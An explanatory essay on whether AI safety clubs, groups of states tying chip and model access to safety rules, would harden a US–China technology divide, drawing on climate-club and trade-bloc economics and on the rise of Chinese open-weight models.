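# Whether AI safety clubs would consolidate rival US-led and China-led technology blocs

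## What an AI safety club is and what would count as two blocs

An AI safety club is a group of states that agree on safety rules for advanced AI and share something valuable, such as chips, models or market access, only with states that follow those rules. As of December 2026, no full club exists. Researchers and company heads have proposed several, most of them centred on the United States and its allies. The United States and China already compete over AI, so a club that grants access on American terms could push excluded states towards Chinese suppliers and complete the division of the world into two technology blocs. Supporters expect instead that states tied to neither power would adopt the safety rules to get the benefits, and that common rules would spread.

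### Why states consider clubs

Safety laws mostly apply only within the country that passes them. Suppose a government requires developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how such a requirement could develop. The company files a structured argument that its training run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power plant does, and a regulator later holds back the release if independent tests go badly. This delays the developer and may keep its product off the market. A country without the requirement becomes an easier place to train models, build data centres or launch first.

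Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a jurisdiction for its laxer rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published in March 2026, likens it to merchants docking a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warned of a "race to the bottom" among states that hope to give their own firms an edge through weak regulation. These concerns are inferred from incentives, and the United Nations University article gives no example of a developer that has moved. Companies will also accept a market's rules if access is valuable enough. Trager and colleagues point out that Apple, Google and other companies adopted European privacy policy to keep their access to the European market.

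Clubs try to use that pull. Economists call a benefit a club good when members can share it without using it up and can exclude outsiders. Entry to a large common market fits this definition well, but chips fit it badly. Because a chip can be in only one data centre at a time, chips are easy to withhold, but each one that goes to a new member is one that an existing member does not get.

A club needs some way to exclude outsiders. Export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before certain goods leave the country, do this for chips. They have begun to cover AI models too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A club could also use a border adjustment, which is a charge on imports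 that makes up for a cost the foreign producer avoided at home. The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) does this for carbon. An AI version would impose a charge on imported products whose makers had skipped the club's safety checks, or ban those products.

Open-weight models make it harder for a club to exclude outsiders. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a model's trained parameters and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so many more states and firms can use an advanced system than could build it.

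### The certification proposal of 2023

Trager and colleagues produced the first detailed design for tying AI trade to safety rules, borrowing heavily from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the result, but leaves enforcement to others. The American aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a country whose supervision falls short, and China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO standards.

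In the AI version, states would set up an International AI Organization. It would write minimum standards with national regulators, drawing on experts from industry and academia. Each state would then turn the standards into its own law. Under the sketch for frontier AI, meaning general systems capable enough to endanger public safety, states would license large models, the firms that train them and large data centres. A developer would have to describe its training procedure, data and hardware to the regulator before building the system, and data centres would have to refuse computing power to anyone without a licence.

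The example thresholds are dated. The model licence would apply from 10^24 operations of training computation, and Belfield puts GPT-4, a model from 2023, at twenty times that. The proposal allows the threshold to be changed.

The organisation would then certify states, never companies. Its auditors would check that a state has written the standards into law and can enforce them. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its firms. States with leading laboratories would carry out their own inspections, partly to stop technical secrets leaking to rivals through an international inspectorate.

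Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state's territory, and would refuse to sell that state specialised chips, models and other inputs. Trager and colleagues argue that trade law's exceptions for safety and national security permit both restrictions, provided they are not disguised protectionism.

An optional, stricter version would require a state to write both bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which every government would rather leave to another. With the bans already in law, punishment would happen unless somebody acted to stop it. The stricter version would be harder to launch, and if one key market left, the arrangement could revert to the weaker version or collapse.

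According to a footnote in the proposal, certification would probably be necessary for a state to receive chips but not sufficient, because present export restrictions seem to depend on other factors too. This matters more for the question of blocs than most of the main text, because a government could pass every safety audit and still get no chips for reasons outside the safety organisation's control.

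The design is open to every state, so it is a worldwide regime that uses a club's incentives. Trager and colleagues discuss "club approaches", in which a group of aligned countries sets the standards by itself, as the most similar approach. Such a group could start sooner, and its members would trust each other with sensitive information, but other states would have less reason to see the rules as legitimate or to follow them. The proposal allows the regime to start small and expand later. It leaves open who should run the organisation. The permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in safe aviation, but their interests in AI regulation diverge.

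### What has become of the idea

No government has founded the organisation. Later authors kept the mechanism but shifted its emphasis from imports to chips. Belfield proposed an agreement under which a state without a certified system of frontier regulation could not import any advanced chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) came closer to describing a full club. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits with poorer members (through subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity and cash) and jointly keep chips and cloud computing from non-members. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its hardware.

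O'Keefe wanted to admit most states willing to accept the package, and left open whether they had to be democracies. The same essay suggests the arrangement might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. That comparison lends some support to the worry that a club would consolidate rival blocs.

By March 2025 there were enough such schemes for Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) to review them in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Some are quite different, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which the United States and China would lead the coalition together.

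The Biden administration's diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, is probably the closest any government has come to safety-conditioned access, meaning access that depends on meeting stated safety requirements. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reads it as a sign that Washington was willing to tie market access to compliance it could verify, and proposes replacing it with an export system tied to safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered possible replacements and recommended keeping tiers and using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", the countries that both powers court. Such deals concern which power a country sides with and need not involve safety standards.

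The idea reached heads of government in June 2026, at the G7 summit in Evian. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called there for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The technology executives wanted China left out, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role, according to PYMNTS. Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reported that the G7 was discussing "trusted partner" access to American models during the same days that China's top diplomat called for a global cooperation body.

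Since then, most of the activity has been pledges and plans. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a private standards body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In October, about 400 researchers called for an international body with enforcement powers (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). In November, Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, which promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that neither the US nor China signed and that nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced.

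The Paris Call has safety rules but no reported benefit that outsiders are denied. Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains launched in December 2025, offers access but is not organised around safety rules. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative, presents itself as open to all. None of these is a safety club, though they can show how states behave when rival coalitions court them. No state has yet been observed deciding whether to accept strict AI safety rules in exchange for chips.

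The United States also has no published standard that it could extend to other countries, and a foreign government cannot comply with criteria it has not seen. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

### When rivalry becomes two blocs

Bloc consolidation means that states sort themselves into two groups with separate members, suppliers and rules, and with fewer and fewer links between the groups. Each of these four features can change without the others, so each needs its own evidence. The divide described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is not enough to show consolidation, because Washington and Beijing can drift apart without any third country changing its suppliers or laws.

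Membership is the easiest feature to observe and to over-interpret. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) sorts AI institutions by whether they are open to all or restricted, and places WAICO at the open end. It classes the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley as a club, although Britain invited China. Restricted membership alone is therefore weak evidence of two blocs. Blocs consolidate only if states in one group stay out of the other.

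Suppliers are the sources of a country's chips, cloud services and models. The United States and its allies dominated the chip supply chain before anyone proposed a club. O'Keefe put their share of its value at more than 90 percent in 2024. A country may therefore buy American chips only because it had no alternative. Better evidence of a bloc would be a country that used to buy from both sides and starts buying from only one.

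Regulatory convergence is the movement of one jurisdiction's rules towards another's, and it can happen even while their governments are in dispute. In 2024 Belfield found that a US executive order (since revoked), the EU's AI Act and a draft Chinese AI law all used the same basic method of applying closer scrutiny to models trained with more computing power. Such convergence counts against consolidation even if the governments never sign an agreement with each other.

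Links between the groups include trade, joint research and shared testing. Some separation is already visible. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that the United Kingdom and Germany integrate with the United States in AI research but not with China. No safety club caused that, so critics cannot blame a club for all of any later gap. They would have to show that the club's conditions made the gap grow faster.

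### Two hypotheses about conditions

On one view, membership conditions deepen the split between blocs. A state that finds the conditions too demanding takes whatever the rival offers, which gives the rival a reason to offer more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that governments unhappy with one institution turn to another or create their own, and that this is particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China. Even O'Keefe, who favours a club, expected it to compete with "more laissez-faire" technological aid from Beijing. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, adds that a closed group cannot inspect the places it has shut out, and that states with no part in writing the rules have little reason to obey them.

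On the other view, conditions draw swing states towards common rules. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his proposed coalition of democracies on this expectation. The best historical support comes from finance. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignored them risked being blacklisted. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, though they concede that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure. The analogy somewhat overstates the leverage of AI clubs, because a blacklisted country had no second financial system of similar size to turn to, whereas a country refused American AI can at least try Chinese models.

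The two views lead to different expectations for each feature:

| Feature | If conditions harden the split | If conditions spread common rules |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | States that join one coalition leave or avoid the other | Swing states join the club and keep their other memberships |
| Suppliers | Members drop Chinese technology; outsiders turn to it | Members go on buying from both sides, under the same safety checks |
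| Rules | China and its partners write separate standards | Outsiders' rules, possibly China's too, move towards the club's |
| Links | Trade, research and testing across the divide shrink | They hold steady or grow |

Both views allow for a swing state joining the club, so its decision to join would not show which view is right. The deciding factor is exclusivity, meaning how much of what the other side offers a state must give up to join. If Brazil, for example, adopted the club's testing rules and kept using Chinese models that passed the tests, common rules would have spread. But if it had to remove Chinese models regardless of their test results, its membership would bring the world closer to two blocs.

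Swing states might also decline to join either bloc. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that capable middle powers can gain influence as intermediaries between Washington and Beijing, certifying and translating for two governments that cannot verify each other's claims. A state that gains influence this way has good reason to keep ties with both, and a club that required it to cut ties with one would have to offer it more than chips.

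## How an offer of access changes a state's choice

Whether a government joins a club depends on what it would gain and what it would have to give up. A simple rule puts these side by side. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. A state joins when

*a* − *k* > *λr*

Here *a* is the extra value of the club's access over what the state can get anyway, *k* is the cost of meeting the safety standard, and *r* is the value of the rival's offer. *λ* (lambda) measures exclusivity as the share of the rival's offer that the state must give up if it joins. It is 0 if members may deal with the rival as they like and 1 if they must break with it completely.

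Suppose a country values the club's chips and models at 10, would spend 3 on a regulator and tests, and gets 8 from China. If it can join and keep everything it gets from China, it gains 7 and joins. If it must give up everything Chinese, it loses 8 to gain 7 and refuses. Its choice switches at *λ* = 7/8, or 0.875, so it would accept a good deal of exclusivity. If substitutes improve, perhaps because a free open-weight model does much of what the club's models do, and *a* falls from 10 to 6, the country switches at 3/8, or 0.375.

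| Share of the rival's offer given up (*λ*) | Net gain from joining if *a* = 10 | Net gain from joining if *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.875 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | −1 | −5 |

In this example, exclusivity affects the country's choice more than the safety standard does. With *a* at 10 and no exclusivity, the country would still join if the cost of the standard tripled from 3 to 9. Under full exclusivity, it would join only if that cost were below 2.

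Exclusivity also does more than the standard to sort states into camps. A costly standard may keep some countries out, and those countries may then buy more from China, but the countries that join stay connected to both sides. Under full exclusivity, a country that joins loses Chinese supply, and one that refuses loses the club's, so every country ends up in one camp.

Only the part of the rival's offer that the club cannot replace belongs in *r*, so counting the whole offer when applying the rule would make *r* too large. A ministry that swaps a Chinese chatbot for an equally good American one loses very little, but access to chips does not make up for losing a Chinese loan for a country's power grid.

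The rule leaves out threats, although either side can punish a state for its choice. It also leaves out network effects, which may make access more valuable, or staying out more harmful, once the state's neighbours have joined. It treats national gain as a government's only concern, but exporters, ministries and voters all influence the decision. Economists have studied each of these problems in climate and trade agreements.

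### Penalties on outsiders

Climate agreements suffer from free-riding. A country pays for its own emission cuts, but most of the benefit goes to other countries, so each would rather let the others cut. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a club whose members would keep a minimum carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on a product's carbon content, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

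Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions based on 2011 data. He combined four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton, with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent. For each of the 44 combinations, he searched for a coalition in which no group of countries could gain by joining or leaving. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 percent to come close to the best possible result, and at $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region.

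In his worked example, the United States decides whether to join a club of rich countries with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Most of this $52.3 billion change, $36.7 billion, comes from the tariffs that the United States could charge the remaining outsiders. The other $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the tariff itself. The change would be smaller if the outsiders imposed tariffs in return.

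A penalty *p* on outsiders adds to the reasons for joining, so the participation rule becomes *a* + *p* − *k* > *λr*. A higher carbon price raises *k* steeply but leaves *p* unchanged, so a strict club loses members. Nordhaus found that, at medium tariff rates, a club with a $100 target achieved a lower average global carbon price than one with a $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff. Bourany (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which a larger climate club is possible only with a lower carbon tax.

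The model behind these results contains only one club, so it cannot show the world splitting into two. Joining never means giving up a rival's offer, so *λ* plays no role. The results therefore don't test the claim that exclusivity matters more than the standard, even though they seem to contradict it. Nordhaus allowed only one club partly because that left 32,768 arrangements to check, compared with about a trillion if the 15 regions could form any number of coalitions. He also thought a single treaty more natural for climate policy, but noted that trade associations and military alliances do form separate groupings. An AI club would have some features of both.

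### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate against the club's tariffs, because the climate treaty would change trade law to forbid it. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, dropped that assumption. They compared a world without trade sanctions, one where only the club uses them, and one where outsiders respond with tariffs at the same rate.

The simplest version of the model has *N* identical countries, of which *k* are in the club (this *k* is unrelated to the cost in the participation rule). A tariff costs its target more than it earns the country that charges it, because it stops some trade that was good for both. In a tariff war between members and outsiders, each country therefore loses a little for every opponent it has. A member faces *N* − *k* outsiders, but if it left, it would face the *k* − 1 remaining members instead. Tariffs give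 it a reason to stay only if leaving would mean more opponents, so *k* must exceed (*N* + 1)/2. With 15 countries, tariffs give members a reason to stay in a club of nine but to leave a club of seven.

Retaliation also makes a club exclusive, even if its charter has no rules about rivals. When outsiders cut their trade with members, a state that joins loses part of what the outsiders offered. China could therefore raise *λ* on its own by punishing countries that joined.

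To estimate realistic magnitudes, Hagen and Schneider ran a detailed trade model of 15 regions and checked every possible coalition. Nordhaus had calculated that, with a climate cost of $25 per ton and a 2 percent tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion a year by forming a club on its own. In Hagen and Schneider's model with retaliation, the same move costs the United States about $10 billion, and it would cost China about $30 billion. No region wants to form a club alone, so having no club is always a stable outcome.

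A club of the whole world can be stable too, if tariffs are high enough. The outcome depends on where the world starts. In most of the simulations, a club that had formed without sanctions fell apart once it began to use them and outsiders retaliated. To hold together, a club needed well over half of world GDP, and Europe and the United States together made up 48 percent in the 2011 data. In *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, a summary of the version published in 2021, Hagen and Schneider call Europe and the United States indispensable to a club that uses sanctions. Their 2022 follow-up, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *New Publication*, argues that trade threats can keep members from leaving a global club but can backfire on a small one.

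It is unclear how to measure the threshold for an AI club. The United States and its allies hold far more than half of the chip supply chain, so China could do them little harm by refusing to sell them advanced chips. But China could instead retaliate with tariffs or limits on other goods. The relevant measure would then be overall trade, where an American-led club has a much smaller lead.

### Who founds the club

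Retaliation does not always defeat a club. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, also let outsiders retaliate, and every country in their model joined. The model uses 2014 trade, production and emissions data for 19 countries and regions. A founding group sets a carbon tax, and the others then decide whether to join. Members trade freely with each other and penalise outsiders with tariffs tailored to each industry.

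Farrokhi and Lashkaripour raised the carbon tax step by step and stopped at the highest level that still brought in everyone. Universal membership is therefore partly a product of how they chose the tax. What varies with the founders is how strict a universal club can be:

| Founders | Highest carbon tax with universal membership | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 per ton | 13.4% |
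| EU and United States | $53 per ton | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 per ton | 28.0% |

An ideal worldwide carbon tax would cut emissions by 41.0 percent in the same model, so the club with China among its founders achieves about two-thirds of that reduction. China adds so much because other countries will accept a more expensive standard when refusing it would cost them access to a larger market.

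The calculation also gives an order in which countries find it worthwhile to join. When the EU and the United States found the club, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey join in the first round, and Japan, Mexico and Saudi Arabia in the fourth. China joins in the fifth, when many of its customers are already members, and India in the sixth. The rounds are steps in a computation and do not correspond to a particular number of years. These results suggest that a club that starts without China could still attract it later.

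There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, the model assumes that the founders keep to the rules as long as they end up better off than before the club existed, whereas Hagen and Schneider let any member leave. The United States has made no commitment to keep to such rules on AI safety. Second, outsiders in the model can retaliate but cannot organise. They keep their existing tariffs against one another, and China cannot offer Indonesia or Saudi Arabia a better deal for staying out.

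The same paper measured what tariffs achieve when they are not a condition of membership. If each country taxes the carbon in its imports, as the EU now does a version of through CBAM, these taxes deliver 3.4 percent of what ideal carbon pricing could. The effect is small because foreign governments gain little by changing their policies, and because much of the world's carbon comes from goods and services that never cross a border. A border charge for AI would probably do little about a dangerous model that a country builds and uses at home.

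### The domino effect

A club may grow because each new member increases the disadvantage of staying outside. *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* (Baldwin, 1993) developed this argument to explain why so many countries were rushing to join regional trade agreements while worldwide trade talks moved slowly.

In his account, when a trading bloc deepens or grows, firms inside it can sell to each other more cheaply, and exporters outside lose business. Those exporters lobby their governments to join, and the extra pressure persuades some that were already close to joining. Because the bloc is now larger, exporters in the remaining countries are at a disadvantage in more markets, and they lobby harder.

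The European Community's decision in 1985 to create a single market set off one such sequence. Austria decided to join in 1989 and Sweden in 1991. Sweden's decision was bad for Finland and Norway, which sold a lot to Sweden, and both applied in 1992, as did Switzerland. In North America, the United States and Mexico announced in 1990 that they would form a free trade area. Canada then decided that it had to join the negotiations, although its earlier agreement with the United States was still unpopular at home.

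Baldwin also explained why firms fight harder against losses than for gains. A new export market attracts competitors, who soon reduce the profits. But a firm earns a return on the factories and brand it has already paid for, and it will spend a good deal to protect that return. Lobbying does not always succeed. In Switzerland, a referendum effectively overturned the government's bid for membership.

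Later data support the general pattern. In *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010) built an index of how strongly existing agreements should push a third country to sign its own. They found contagion in their data, and the finding held across different samples and statistical methods.

An AI club could work in a similar way. If data-centre operators in one country obtained advanced chips through membership, their competitors next door would soon complain to their own government. This is the best reason to think that a small club would grow. However, the countries that joined the European Community had few alternatives, since the Community and its neighbours bought about three-quarters of their exports. A swing state in AI has suppliers in both blocs. A Chinese-led coalition could start its own domino effect, and Baldwin's mechanism would then produce two growing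 blocs as easily as one.

### Building blocks and stumbling blocks

The trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade blocs are building blocks or stumbling blocks on the way to global free trade. Baldwin's *Bigthink Regionalism* treats this as one of the two main questions about blocs' effect on the trading system. He had leaned towards building blocks in *Multilateralising Regionalism* (2006), whose subtitle calls the tangle of overlapping agreements "building blocs on the path to global free trade".

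A bloc becomes a building block for wider cooperation when outsiders want to join and members let them in, but a stumbling block when members would lose a privilege by sharing it. For example, a Mexican factory with special access to American buyers has no reason to want a Brazilian factory to get the same access.

An AI club that mainly offers access to chips could become a stumbling block in the same way. Its members have to divide the chips among themselves, so they have a reason to refuse new members, at least while chips are scarce. Members of a club that shares market access or models have less reason to refuse them.

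The form of the agreement also affects a state's choice. A country can belong to several free trade areas at once, because each member keeps its own tariffs on outsiders. It can belong to only one customs union, because all members charge outsiders the same tariffs. Free trade areas can therefore overlap and perhaps merge, while customs unions divide countries into separate blocs. In the participation rule, *λ* is low for a free trade area and high for a customs union.

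### Which assumptions fail for AI

One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves. Customs officers can tax a shipment of steel without the producer's consent, but AI models are easy to copy and much harder to control, and Chinese open-weight models already give non-members a substitute. The value of the access the club offers, *a*, therefore tends to fall over time unless members keep producing something better.

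The penalty also differs from the tariffs Nordhaus chose. A small tariff benefits the country that charges it, so members have no reason to go easy on outsiders. Refusing to sell chips hurts both sides, as most sanctions do, because the seller loses a customer and collects no tariff revenue. While chips are scarce, the seller loses little because it can find another buyer. Once supply catches up, each member will be tempted to let its own firms sell, and the club's threat will become less believable.

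Nordhaus also ruled out payments between members, because arguments over shares can break up a coalition. In his example, three countries split a gain of 300 equally, but two of them could take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Whatever the split, some pair could gain this way. A uniform carbon price avoids the problem because everyone negotiates over a single number. An AI club would have to decide how many chips each member gets, which is the kind of division he wanted to avoid. Its safety standard would not reduce to one number either.

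Partial membership may also achieve less in an AI safety club than in a climate club. If countries with 90 percent of emissions join a climate club, the world gets much of the benefit. Some AI risks do not shrink in proportion to membership, because one developer outside the rules might be enough to cause a disaster. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model and warned that they raise different problems. Members of a club who worry about such risks have a stronger reason than members of a climate club to bring in the last few capable states, above all China.

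Military benefits are the biggest problem for the analogy with climate clubs. Cleaner air in Germany does not threaten anyone. Nordhaus found that countries outside a club with modest tariffs were better off than if there were no club, because they gained more from other countries' emission cuts than they lost in trade. Safer AI could also benefit outsiders by preventing accidents that would have reached them. But advanced chips and models also help armies and intelligence services, and the military advantage they give lasts only while the other side lacks them. Members that want that advantage will not offer China entry on terms that would end it.

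Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, reaches a similarly mixed view using cases from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing rather than a formal model. Governments have to weigh the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk that national rules fragment. Lancieri argues that this may push countries with similar interests into clubs, but that conflicting interests and high stakes also encourage states to act alone.

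The military side also changes the rival's behaviour. In the climate models, governments weigh only their own economic gains and losses, and they retaliate with tariffs. If Beijing sees an AI club as part of an effort to contain China, keeping a country such as Indonesia out of the club may matter more to Beijing than anything it earns there. Beijing would then have reason to offer Indonesia more than an ordinary supplier would, which raises *r* and reduces how much exclusivity the club can demand.

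## Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to club access

On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Any government can download them from Hugging Face, an American website for sharing AI models, without joining a club or meeting a safety standard. Europa Press' *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model came close to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at coding and did better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each such release lowers *a*, the extra value of club access in the participation rule.

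### What a government gets and what it has to add

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists the benefits of downloadable weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for the computing. The developer cannot change or retire their copy. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), some researchers were still using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, weeks after its release, partly because nobody could roll it back.

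A state that uses a closed model over the internet has no such protection. When Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's top models in June, the company had to disable the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

A club could also cut off access for a member that broke its rules, but the threat is weaker if the member has a downloaded model in reserve. The member would then lose only whatever advantage the club's models have over that one. Storing a copy costs very little, so a cautious government could keep one from the day it joined.

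Running the copy costs more, because the whole model has to be in memory. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token, or fragment of text. NVIDIA, the American chip designer, lists the weights of the previous version, Kimi K3, in a four-bit format. In that format, 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. NVIDIA's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least five chips, and more to leave room for the text that users send.

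A ministry or a university could afford that. Serving a whole civil service or school system takes many such servers, along with electricity and engineers to keep them working. A downloaded model also does not improve by itself. To keep up, the government has to download, test and adapt each new version, and it depends on the developer to keep publishing them.

A free model therefore replaces a club's models but makes its chips more useful. In the earlier invented example, the club's access was worth 10. Suppose models account for 6 of this and chips for 4. If a free model cuts the value of the club's models to 2, *a* falls to 6, and the state will give up at most 3/8 of the rival's offer. But if the free model also raises the value of the chips from 4 to 6, *a* is 8 and the limit is 5/8. A club that offers chips loses less to open-weight models than one that offers only closed models.

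### How large the capability gap is

Testers often express the gap as a lag, the time since an American model first reached the same level. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines tests of mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In May, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind.

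The combined figure hides large differences between tasks. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent, for GLM-5.2 and three closed American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
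| Rewriting software in another language, non-public test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building software attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score so close to the maximum in mathematics that the test can no longer separate them. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as high as the two best models. PortBench is probably better evidence than the public tests because developers cannot train on a test they have never seen. A government might lose almost nothing by using GLM-5.2 as a tutor for schools, but would lose a good deal by using it for software agents.

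In cybersecurity, AISI found that the best open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this figure does not predict future lags. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had observed, and open-weight developers may take longer to match them.

Moonshot's models are newer than GLM-5.2 and have narrowed the gap on some measures. Kimi K3, announced in July, beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose and published the benchmarks itself. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on an index that combines several benchmarks, two more than GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and three fewer than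 Opus 5.5. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports these scores and notes that no open-weight model had come so close before.

By early December, however, EconoTimes reported a score of 46 to 47 on the same index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Published weights don't get worse, so Artificial Analysis has presumably changed its tests or its scale, and the October and December scores are not comparable. The December scores better reflect the current gap. EconoTimes also reports that on a separate measure, the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model after a lag of 93 days.

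Estimates of the gap for 2026 thus range from about three to eight months, depending on the model and the test. For a swing state, the main benefit of access to a club's closed models is getting new capabilities that much sooner. This could matter a lot in cyber defence, where a few months can determine who finds a weakness first, but very little in translating government forms.

### Price and use

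The best Chinese models are no longer always cheap, despite their reputation. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. According to Willison, OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charges twice as much for Opus 5.5.

List prices can mislead, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same job. AISI compared the cost per task for pairs of models, using cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but a government that runs its own copy would pay for chips and power instead.

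*Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a download by a hobbyist who never runs the model counts the same as one by a company that serves it to millions of people. The figure also excludes closed models, which can't be downloaded.

Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026). OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, and it measures use by counting tokens. Its count excludes use through ChatGPT and by companies that buy directly from OpenAI.

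Both counts are worldwide totals. They show that Chinese models are popular with developers, including many in rich countries, but not whether Brazil or Indonesia depends on them more than Germany does. Evidence of bloc consolidation would have to come from national figures, especially on which models governments and large companies use.

### Open-weight models from Amazon and Mistral

Free models also come from outside China. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo matched Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index after 177 days, according to EconoTimes. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

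Western open-weight models, like Chinese ones, reduce *a*, the value of a club's closed models, but they don't draw states towards China. They also reduce *r*, the part of China's offer that a club cannot replace, because a member that had to give up Kimi could switch to Ergo. Chinese open-weight models make states less willing to accept exclusivity, whereas Western ones could make them more willing if they lower *r* more than *a*.

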